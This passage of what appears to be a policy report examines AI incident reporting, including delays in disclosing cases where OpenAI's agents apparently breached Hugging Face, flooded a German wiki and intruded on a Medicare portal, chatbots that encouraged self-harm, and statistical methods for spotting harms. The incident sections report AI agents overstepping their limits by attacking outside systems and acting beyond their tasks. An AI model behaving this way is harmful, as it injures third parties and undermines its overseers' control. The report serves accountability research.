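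Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said that it had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police thus had a report within about five days of the start of the attack, but without the developer's name. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion, but the records of the agents were at OpenAI. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) published its notice the next day.

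The German wiki incident took much longer to become public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The first post appeared on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, the site started receiving visits from addresses on OpenAI's network that resembled a person browsing, and the posting stopped the next day. Outside researchers published their account on 4 September, 103 days after the first post, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September.

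The 21 June visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew by then, but they don't prove that the company understood what its agents were doing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of the episode weeks before the report came out. If it knew on 21 June, it stayed silent for 75 days. The researchers worked from the wiki's edit history, which anyone could have read. The moderator had access to the same traffic in June, and some of the account names included "OpenAI", but a volunteer who sees thousands of strange posts will most likely treat them as spam.

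OpenAI published six further cases on 16 September. The delay between discovery and publication is known or partly known for five of them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 9 August, 9 July and 25 May, so the delays were 38, 69 and 114 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates a file upload to October 2025, and this appears to be the same upload that Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, detection alone took about seven months.

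Anthropic was quicker to tell officials about the espionage campaign. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said it detected suspicious activity in mid-September and coordinated with the authorities over the next ten days, while it was still investigating. The public learned of the campaign about two months after detection. A developer has less to fear from reporting a case like this, because it can present itself as having caught an attacker.

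Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during the company's own misconfigured evaluations. These dated back to April, so the earliest incident had stayed out of public view for about three months or more. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI is therefore not the only company with delayed disclosures, although its delays are the best documented.

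### Incidents before release

Five of the seven cases arose in testing, but this does not mean that testing is more dangerous than deployment, because the available cases overrepresent what is easiest to find. Developers can search records of their own test runs, whereas customers' conversations are private and some customers have arranged for nothing to be stored. Test versions may also lack safeguards that the public version has.

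Incidents in testing should be the most useful to a regulator who wants to act before a model reaches scale, because the developer can still hold the model back. But a law that covers only products on the market excludes these incidents, and the American state laws mostly require reports only after an injury.

An earlier warning might have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's addresses appeared on the wiki 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the company had told an authority within 72 hours, officials would have had more than two weeks to ask what else its agents were doing. They might well have done nothing, since posts on an abandoned website look trivial and OpenAI treated them as a research matter. The Medicare intrusion also came before the Hugging Face attack, and reports of both incidents would have been harder to dismiss, but OpenAI did not find the intrusion until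 August.

OpenAI later commissioned two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period was reasonable for studying one attack, but examining it could not have revealed the wiki or Medicare portal events, which had both ended in June.

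### Harm to people who use chatbots

A computer break-in leaves traces on a machine whose owner has a reason to inspect it. But when a conversation with an AI system contributes to a death, the family may not find the evidence until they look through the person's phone.

The parents of the 16-year-old in the table sued OpenAI in August 2025, about four months after his death. They allege that he killed himself after ChatGPT encouraged him. In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about his death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports.

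The California and Delaware attorneys general had spent months reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, so they were already in regular contact with the company. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* describes their role as overseeing its safety mission. Yet their letter, sent days after the lawsuit, cited "deeply troubling reports" of dangerous conversations. This doesn't establish how they first heard of the deaths, but it suggests that public attention, rather than a routine report, prompted them to act.

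States have since gone to court themselves. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Florida had sued earlier that year, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. If Florida can prove this, the problem in those cases was that OpenAI didn't pass on what its employees knew. If it can't, the company may simply have missed the harm. A shorter reporting deadline would help only if employees knew about the harm.

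After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that it had banned the suspect's account about eight months earlier, in June 2025, for content connected with violence. It had considered alerting the Canadian police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Reuters counts more than 30 lawsuits over the shooting from people who say that ChatGPT harmed them. Whether it contributed to the attack is for the courts to decide.

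An incident-reporting law might not have changed that decision. In June 2025, there was a worrying user but no incident yet, and the natural recipient of a report was the police rather than an AI regulator. If companies set a very low threshold for referring users, police would receive the private conversations of many people who are writing fiction or venting anger. A regulator could still learn something from totals, such as how many accounts a company bans for violent content and how many of those it refers to the police.

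Lawsuits are a slow form of warning because relatives have to suspect that a chatbot contributed to a death, find a lawyer and be willing to make the death public. But a court can compel a company to produce its records, which few families could obtain by asking.

### A study of 480 incidents

These are the cases that became prominent. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers a much larger set. It starts from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and keeps the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, excluding malicious misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes.

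They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that the companies had followed the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the duty to report serious incidents, for example, the program looked for a marker of severity combined with words that indicated a report.

Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems seemed to apply. Of all the incidents, 57.5% ended with some kind of recall, suspension or removal, but mostly in reaction to harm that had already happened.

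The 82.9% does not measure lawbreaking, because the high-risk rules had not taken effect and companies had no legal duty under them during the period. Companies may also have made confidential reports that never reached the press. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence can reflect either a failure or a gap in public documentation, although they often call the result "non-compliance".

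The 5% is probably also too low, because the database consists of publicly known failures and will rarely include a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly. That bias could be large, since OpenAI alone has admitted to dozens of events in testing that it had not made public. The safer conclusion is that when an AI harm becomes public, outsiders have usually found it first.

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. The internally detected group is small. The program also used the method of detection to judge whether monitoring had taken place, so a company that had found its own incident was bound to score better. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether more monitoring would lead to better conduct.

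### California's suit and the 80 incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". According to the state, OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's office. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

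IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure counts cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from the Hugging Face breach to an agent that uploaded a harmless file. The figure also comes without the number of test runs, so it can't show whether such events are common or becoming more common.

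If nobody was injured, California's Act required a report only where its narrow deception clause applied, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the Act 80 times. The two claims that IBTimes UK describes rest on older law. One alleges unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and the other alleges a public nuisance. The state learned the total while investigating a company whose agents were already in the news, and it might never have asked otherwise.

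The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. A spokesperson said that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively and would continue to. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its complaint.

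### Reasons not to look

A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and each may bring a lawsuit, bad publicity or a duty to report. California's law puts a heavier burden on developers that search, because its reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a company that never discovers one can't be late in reporting it.

OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80, which became one of the most quoted lines in the case against it. Its competitors' lawyers will have seen the danger and may now advise their clients not to compile such a total.

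A company can also avoid reporting an incident, without hiding anything, through how it classifies the incident. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI classified the wiki episode as research and the Hugging Face breach as security. Security incidents go through an established response process. OpenAI had usually written up research findings in papers or in the documents that accompany a new model, which can take months. It has since said that the distinction between research and security is becoming harder to maintain. According to Gizmodo, it has also denied that its legal team discouraged investigation of the wiki episode.

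Companies also have reasons to look for harms their agents cause. They need to know how their agents behave if they want to sell them, and it is embarrassing when strangers reconstruct an incident from a public website. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of old runs and notified organisations it might otherwise never have contacted. But that search began after a scandal, and a regulator would want companies to do the same routinely.

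### How to make reporting more likely

OpenAI responded with a voluntary framework, which it published with the six cases on 16 September. Any employee can flag a possible incident. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare intrusion would probably have been one of these, so some of the cases that outsiders most need to know about have no deadline.

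The framework lets OpenAI publish before it has fixed the behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. OpenAI still decides what to release, and it warns readers not to use the reports to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

Whistleblower protection helps employees report harms that their company would rather keep quiet. Under California's Act, developers may not punish staff who work on critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. An employee who knew about the wiki posts in June might have doubted that the protection applied. No whistleblower could have reported the Medicare intrusion in June or July if, as the records suggest, nobody at OpenAI had noticed it yet.

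Confidentiality reduces the damage to a company's reputation, and the American state laws already keep developers' reports out of public records. Extending that secrecy to victims would be a mistake. Services Australia, for example, could not repair its portal until OpenAI told it about the weakness. An authority can pass on such technical details without naming the company.

Penalties for late reports are harder to design. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company faces no penalty for incidents it never looks for. If it runs from the event, a company that searches old records will find incidents it is already late to report, and may stop searching. Legislators could require developers to search their agents' records at regular intervals, and waive the penalty for lateness when they find an old incident themselves and report it promptly. The heavier fines would apply to incidents that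 an outsider found first and that a routine search would have caught. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have benefited from finding the Medicare intrusion in August, and would have had a strong reason to search in June.

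## How many reports it takes to recognise a harm

Officials can seldom tell from one report whether a model has a flaw. If a user complains that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, the model may be giving the same advice to thousands of others, or the user may have misread the answer. A second and third report are stronger evidence of a flaw, but if the flaw is real, people go on being hurt while officials wait for those reports.

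### Harms before recognition

Suppose that each conversation with a model causes a particular harm with probability *p*, that a share *r* of these harms is reported to the authority, and that officials need *k* reports to see a pattern. (In the earlier inequality, *p* and *r* stood for delays instead.) Each conversation produces a report with probability *pr*, so *k* reports take about *k*/(*pr*) conversations. Multiplying by *p* shows that about *k*/*r* harms have occurred by then.

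If a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, 5% of cases are reported and officials need five reports to recognise it, recognition takes on average about one billion conversations and 100 harms, 95 of which go unreported. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. With ordinary random variation, the fifth report could arrive after as few as 30 harms or as many as 200.

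About *k*/*r* people are hurt before officials recognise a harm, whatever its probability *p*. A rarer harm takes more conversations to reach that number. Officials can lower the number only by raising the reporting rate or acting on fewer reports. Doubling the rate to 10% would lower the number hurt from 100 to 50, and acting on three reports instead of five would lower it to 60.

Faster use brings the date of recognition forward but leaves the 100 harms unchanged. What grows with scale is the harm during any delay that follows, as the same illustrative inputs show:

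| Conversations a day | Time to the fifth report | Harms by then | Added by a 48-hour delay | Added by a 15-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 days | 100 | 2 | 15 |
| 100 million | 10 days | 100 | 20 | 150 |
| 1 billion | 1 day | 100 | 200 | 1,500 |

The two delays are California's present deadline and the one its expert panel proposed. For a lightly used model, the choice between them makes little difference. At a billion conversations a day, the shorter deadline would prevent 1,300 harms if the developer or the authority acted as soon as the reports came in. If a remedy then took four weeks, as in the earlier example, another 2,800 people would be harmed in that time.

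All of this assumes that somebody reports the harm. If it falls below the legal threshold and nobody volunteers a report, *r* is zero and no amount of use will reveal a pattern. Developers' automated monitoring can raise *r*, but only to a limited extent. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What the absence of reports shows

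Regulators also have to interpret an absence of reports. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the risk in each trial is no higher than about 3 in *n*. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If an event has probability *x* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *x* gives approximately 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

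Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the results were compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 120 in 1,000 in another, because some surgeons had reported on very few patients.

A developer that runs 30,000 test conversations without a harmful answer can claim, at best, that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would still allow up to 100,000 harmful answers. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a harmful answer, and they would have to resemble real users' conversations.

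With incident reports, the rule gives a bound on *pr*, the probability of a reported harm. If no reports arrive, the expected number of reports could still be as high as three, which means up to 3/*r* harms. At a reporting rate of 5%, that is 60 harms. This figure is the same after a million conversations as after a billion, although 60 harms in a billion conversations imply a much lower risk for each user than 60 in a million.

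The upper bound is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such conservative bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions and decisions. Suppose a regulator listed 50 conceivable harms, assumed that each occurred once in 10,000 conversations, and multiplied by a billion conversations a day. It would prepare for five million injuries a day and give the most attention to whatever developers had tested least. The paper recommends combining the data with all other available information and considering the full range of plausible risks. For a new model, that information would include its predecessor's record, which may cover billions of conversations. That record would be of little use for estimating a harm that depends on a capability the predecessor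 lacked.

### Rare, common and catastrophic harms

The number of reports officials need, *k*, depends mostly on the background rate, which is how often the same harm would occur without the AI system.

A few reports are enough for a harm that is rare and distinctive. If a chatbot tells people to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, reports from three users who did so and saved their conversations would probably convince anybody that the chatbot was the cause. People hardly ever mix these products otherwise, so coincidence is a poor explanation, and each conversation shows where the idea came from.

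*False-positives in spontaneous reporting* (Begaud, Moride and colleagues, 1994) proposed using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, to work out how many coincidental reports a drug regulator should expect. If chance alone would produce 0.1 reports on average, the probability of three or more is about 1 in 6,500, so three reports are strong evidence of harm. Three reports are almost worthless as evidence if chance would produce two on average, because three or more would then turn up about a third of the time.

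Regulators can easily apply a threshold meant for one harm to another that it does not fit. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, an analysis of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used the customary minimum of three cases. It acknowledges that researchers had proposed this minimum for reactions with far lower background risks, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction with a background risk of 0.00012%. The background risk of pathological gambling is 1.1%, about 9,000 times higher.

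To estimate how many coincidental cases to expect, officials need the background rate and the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which harms are counted. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug safety specialists, suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times the observed number of cases, to allow for under-reporting. An AI regulator could do the same if it knew how many people had used the model.

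Common harms are much harder to recognise. Suppose officials expect 10,000 cases of some illness among a model's users in a year. Even if the model has no effect, the count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of 10,000). Officials would need to see more than about 200 extra cases, or two standard deviations, before they could reasonably rule out chance. If the model caused 200 extra cases, the count would exceed that threshold only about half the time.

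If the estimate of the background could be wrong by 5% either way, the excess would have to exceed about 540. Having more users does not solve this problem. With a million expected cases, random variation shrinks to 0.2% of the total, but the background estimate could still be wrong by 5%. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised social withdrawal from 2.0% to 2.1% of a billion users. The extra million people are more than a hundred times what chance would explain, but they are only 5% of the background, so officials who had overestimated the usual rate by that much would see nothing unusual.

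These figures assume a complete count of cases. If only 5% of cases reach officials, the officials should expect 500 reports and would need about 45 more, representing 900 extra cases, to rule out chance. A change in reporting can also look like a change in harm. If a newspaper story raised the reporting rate from 5% to 6%, 100 more reports would arrive without any more people falling ill.

When a harm is common, details in a report can sometimes help show whether an AI system contributed to it. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, many will die by suicide each year whatever the chatbot does, so a person's use of one before their death is very weak evidence that it contributed. A record of the chatbot encouraging that person for months is much stronger evidence, though it does not prove that the person would otherwise have lived. For harms of this kind, officials may learn more from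 a few complete conversations than from a count of thousands of deaths.

For a catastrophe, *k* has to be zero. No regulator can wait for five attacks that each kill 50 people, so the only useful reports are about precursors, such as an agent's blocked attempt to enter a power company's network. The same arithmetic applies to precursors. If officials need five reports and 5% of attempts are reported, about 100 attempts will happen before they see a pattern. If one attempt in a thousand ends in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster by then is almost 10%. With a reporting rate of 50%, officials would see the pattern after about ten attempts, when the chance of disaster would be 1%.

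Nobody knows what proportion of precursors lead to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, if 100 attempts have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 3%. Officials also have to judge whether the precursors share a cause with the disaster they fear, since they may learn little about capable attempts from clumsy ones that simple security blocks. For now, they have few precursors to study. Sidhu and colleagues report that established high-risk industries collect near misses as a formal part of detection, but find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

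Incidents are also hard to count, whatever the kind of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki could count as one incident or about 17,000. The formula assumes that reports are independent, so five reports of one death should count once, while five deaths in different cities should count five times, even if a developer reports them on one form.

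### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators have long had to find new side effects in databases of reports without knowing how many patients took each drug. Their usual screening method, disproportionality analysis, compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs.

Here is the method applied to an invented database of reports about chatbots:

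| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

Delusions make up 10% of the reports about Chatbot A and 2% of the reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 5. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give common thresholds for further investigation: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Chatbot A meets all three thresholds.

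This does not mean that Chatbot A is five times as dangerous. Suppose it has 200 million users and the other chatbots have 100 million between them. Chatbot A then has 0.1 reports of delusions per million users, and the others have 0.8. Its rate is an eighth of theirs, and delusions stand out only because its users report so little else. Estimating risk from a disproportion therefore requires exposure data, such as the number of users. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the method to compare the safety of different drugs, because the number of people who took each drug is unknown and people may report problems with some drugs more readily than others.

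AI regulators mostly lack usage figures. For most AI harms, these figures do not exist or are not public, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The company that runs a hosted model could easily supply them, but nobody can count the uses of a downloaded open-weight model.

Even as a first screen, the method needs a large and varied collection of reports. Cutroneo and colleagues call a database of 500 reports small. Under the American state laws, an authority may receive a handful a year, nearly all about extreme events, and would have no ordinary reports for comparison. A broader voluntary system would provide ordinary reports but also bring two biases that Cutroneo and colleagues describe. Publicity can prompt a rush of reports about one product and one harm, and a frequently reported harm can mask a rarer one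 by inflating the total. After a run of lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, a new fault in financial advice could be hard to find.

They consider the method best suited to rare reactions that are typically caused by drugs, and recommend healthcare records for common conditions such as heart disease and cancer. In either case, specialists have to read the individual reports before drawing a conclusion, but researchers often skip this step. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 suspected new reactions from report databases and found no study that confirmed any of them. One later study, of antiviral drugs and miscarriage, found no link. Most of the 56 remained untested, so some may be real, but a regulator that had restricted every suspected drug would have acted on very little evidence.

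### OpenAI's measurement of its own users

The best-known figures on chatbot users' mental health came from a developer that searched its own conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the size of three overlapping groups among people who used ChatGPT in a given week: 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

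ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. No incident reporting system would have produced these numbers, because most of these people had no reason to think an incident had occurred, and some were in no condition to report one.

OpenAI warns that these rough estimates may change materially, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect because the cases are so rare. It also says that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false positives would make up 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted each week. Expert judgement also varies in this field. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

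The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are unwell. People in distress may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot at night, when nobody else is awake. The 0.15% figure would be the same whether ChatGPT had worsened these people's distress or relieved it. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as people "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help", but OpenAI had counted signs of illness, not requests for help.

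To learn whether its model causes harm, OpenAI would need a comparison, for instance between similar people who used different versions of the model. It did compare the versions' answers, and estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the measurement is sound, that is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but it does not show how many people suffered less harm.

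A regulator could regularly ask every large developer for such estimates. It would have to settle the definitions first, because OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If the company changed its detection system and the share fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, outsiders could not tell whether users were doing better.

### What public incident databases can show

Without official data, researchers rely on two public collections built mostly from news. Volunteers submit articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which describe an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312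 hazards.

The two totals differ so much partly because of how the collections work. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after a death can appear as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025, of which three remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

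Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that a harm must pass through to enter either database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms reaching each of these six stages passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. The real proportions are unknown and depend on the harm. A shocking chatbot answer to an articulate American has a good chance of being included, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has almost none.

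The databases still show that a kind of harm has occurred at least once and give a minimum number of cases, often with details that help others recognise the harm. But the count can rise because models have become more harmful, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate harm from exposure by estimating each independently and comparing two periods. If exposure is growing, they classify a harm as "escalating" when harm per use is also growing and "mitigating" when it is not. If exposure is falling, the corresponding classes are "concentrating" and "receding". If the evidence is too weak, they call the trend unclassifiable.

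Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only six of the 12 were about individual people. The researchers used OpenAI's estimates, surveys and web traffic to calculate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, but their number rose by about two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

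The 4 million figure is probably too high. It applies the failure rates from OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations to all conversations of this kind, and OpenAI states that these rates do not represent average use. It also assumes that users of other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT users. The direction of the trend is more reliable, because a constant error cancels out in a comparison of the two years. Comparing the six individual cases with either figure would not give a reporting rate, since most bad responses do not lead to an injury that a journalist could report.

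The label "mitigating" can also mislead when a harm has grown in absolute terms. A regulator can use the rate to judge whether chatbots are improving, but it needs the number of cases to plan crisis services. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not publish how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

Press-based databases could improve if companies contributed to them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, says companies have not done so because a written account of harm may have to be disclosed in court, where it would help the people suing. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harm. These could be very valuable to a regulator because they are far more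 numerous than formal incidents and the company knows how many users it has. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which they already have ways of sharing information. That is politically sensible, but it would leave harms to chatbot users until later.

### Models that change before the reports arrive

The formula assumes the model stays the same until the *k*th report. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day and its developer replaces it after seven weeks. With the earlier inputs, it will cause about 49 harms in that time, of which two or three will be reported. Officials have only about a 10% chance of receiving the five reports they need, so the model will most likely be withdrawn before anyone recognises the flaw.

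If the next version has the same flaw, officials can add its reports to the old ones and reach a total of five in about seven more weeks. But they can tell whether the flaw has survived only if the reports identify the version.

Yearly figures hide such changes. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of the relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Their 2025 average, about 33%, matches none of these rates. An official who relied on it in early 2026 would have thought the current rate was four times higher than it was. If the order had been reversed, the same average would have hidden that the model was rapidly getting worse.

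Reports therefore need to include the exact version, and developers need to say how much each version was used. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template includes the software version. California requires only a plain description of the incident, which might not include the version.

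## How long reports took to reveal harms from drugs, devices and vehicles

Drug regulators have relied on reports of suspected side effects for about six decades, long enough for researchers to measure how well the reports work. Doctors and patients send them, mostly voluntarily, after a drug has passed its trials and gone on sale.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety communications. Of the 222 medicines, 71 (32%) had at least one of these events. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval.

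Those 4.2 years cover every step from event to intervention, and the study can't show which step took longest. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because certain harms appear only after years of treatment. Only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals. In most cases, officials learned that doctors should change how they used a drug rather than stop using it.

Medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, and those approved close to the agency's deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, perhaps because the quickest reviews went to drugs with the clearest evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and gives a median of 2.2 years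 to the first safety action. This study also counted additions to a label's ordinary warnings, which made up most of the actions, so the shorter median doesn't show that the FDA had become twice as fast.

### How many side effects go unreported

Researchers estimate the reporting rate by looking for every side effect in a group of patients and checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

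If officials need five reports to recognise a harm and 6% of cases are reported, about 83 people will have suffered it by then. The number is 33 if 15% of cases are reported, and 250 if 2% are, a rate within the range that Hazell and Shakir found.

Doctors don't reliably report even severe and unusual drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, the rare skin reaction for which three reports might be enough to raise suspicion. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. But staff at one Australian centre reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs. Such a large gap suggests reporting depends heavily on local habits, which a regulator can try to change.

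### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a harm that reports failed to reveal in time. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved it in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. The drug raised the risk of heart attack, which is common among the older people who take arthritis drugs. *The Tell-Tale Heart* points out that a doctor in the early years would have been very unlikely to connect a patient's heart attack with the drug and report it.

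The first strong evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to find out whether the drug was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial compared the two drugs in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The FDA received these results in June 2000, about a year after approving Vioxx.

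VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers preferred the second explanation, as NEJM Clinician recounts. The American label gained a warning in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA had the results. On 7 September 2004, Merck was still faxing Australian doctors to reassure them that the drug was safe for the heart, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. It withdrew Vioxx three weeks later, when another trial, APPROVe, found that patients who had taken the drug for over 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. APPROVe was also designed for another purpose, to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel.

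The delay of more than four years between the two trials was therefore mostly a delay in interpreting the evidence. The FDA had evidence of a possible harm while the drug was fairly new, but nobody ran a trial to settle the question.

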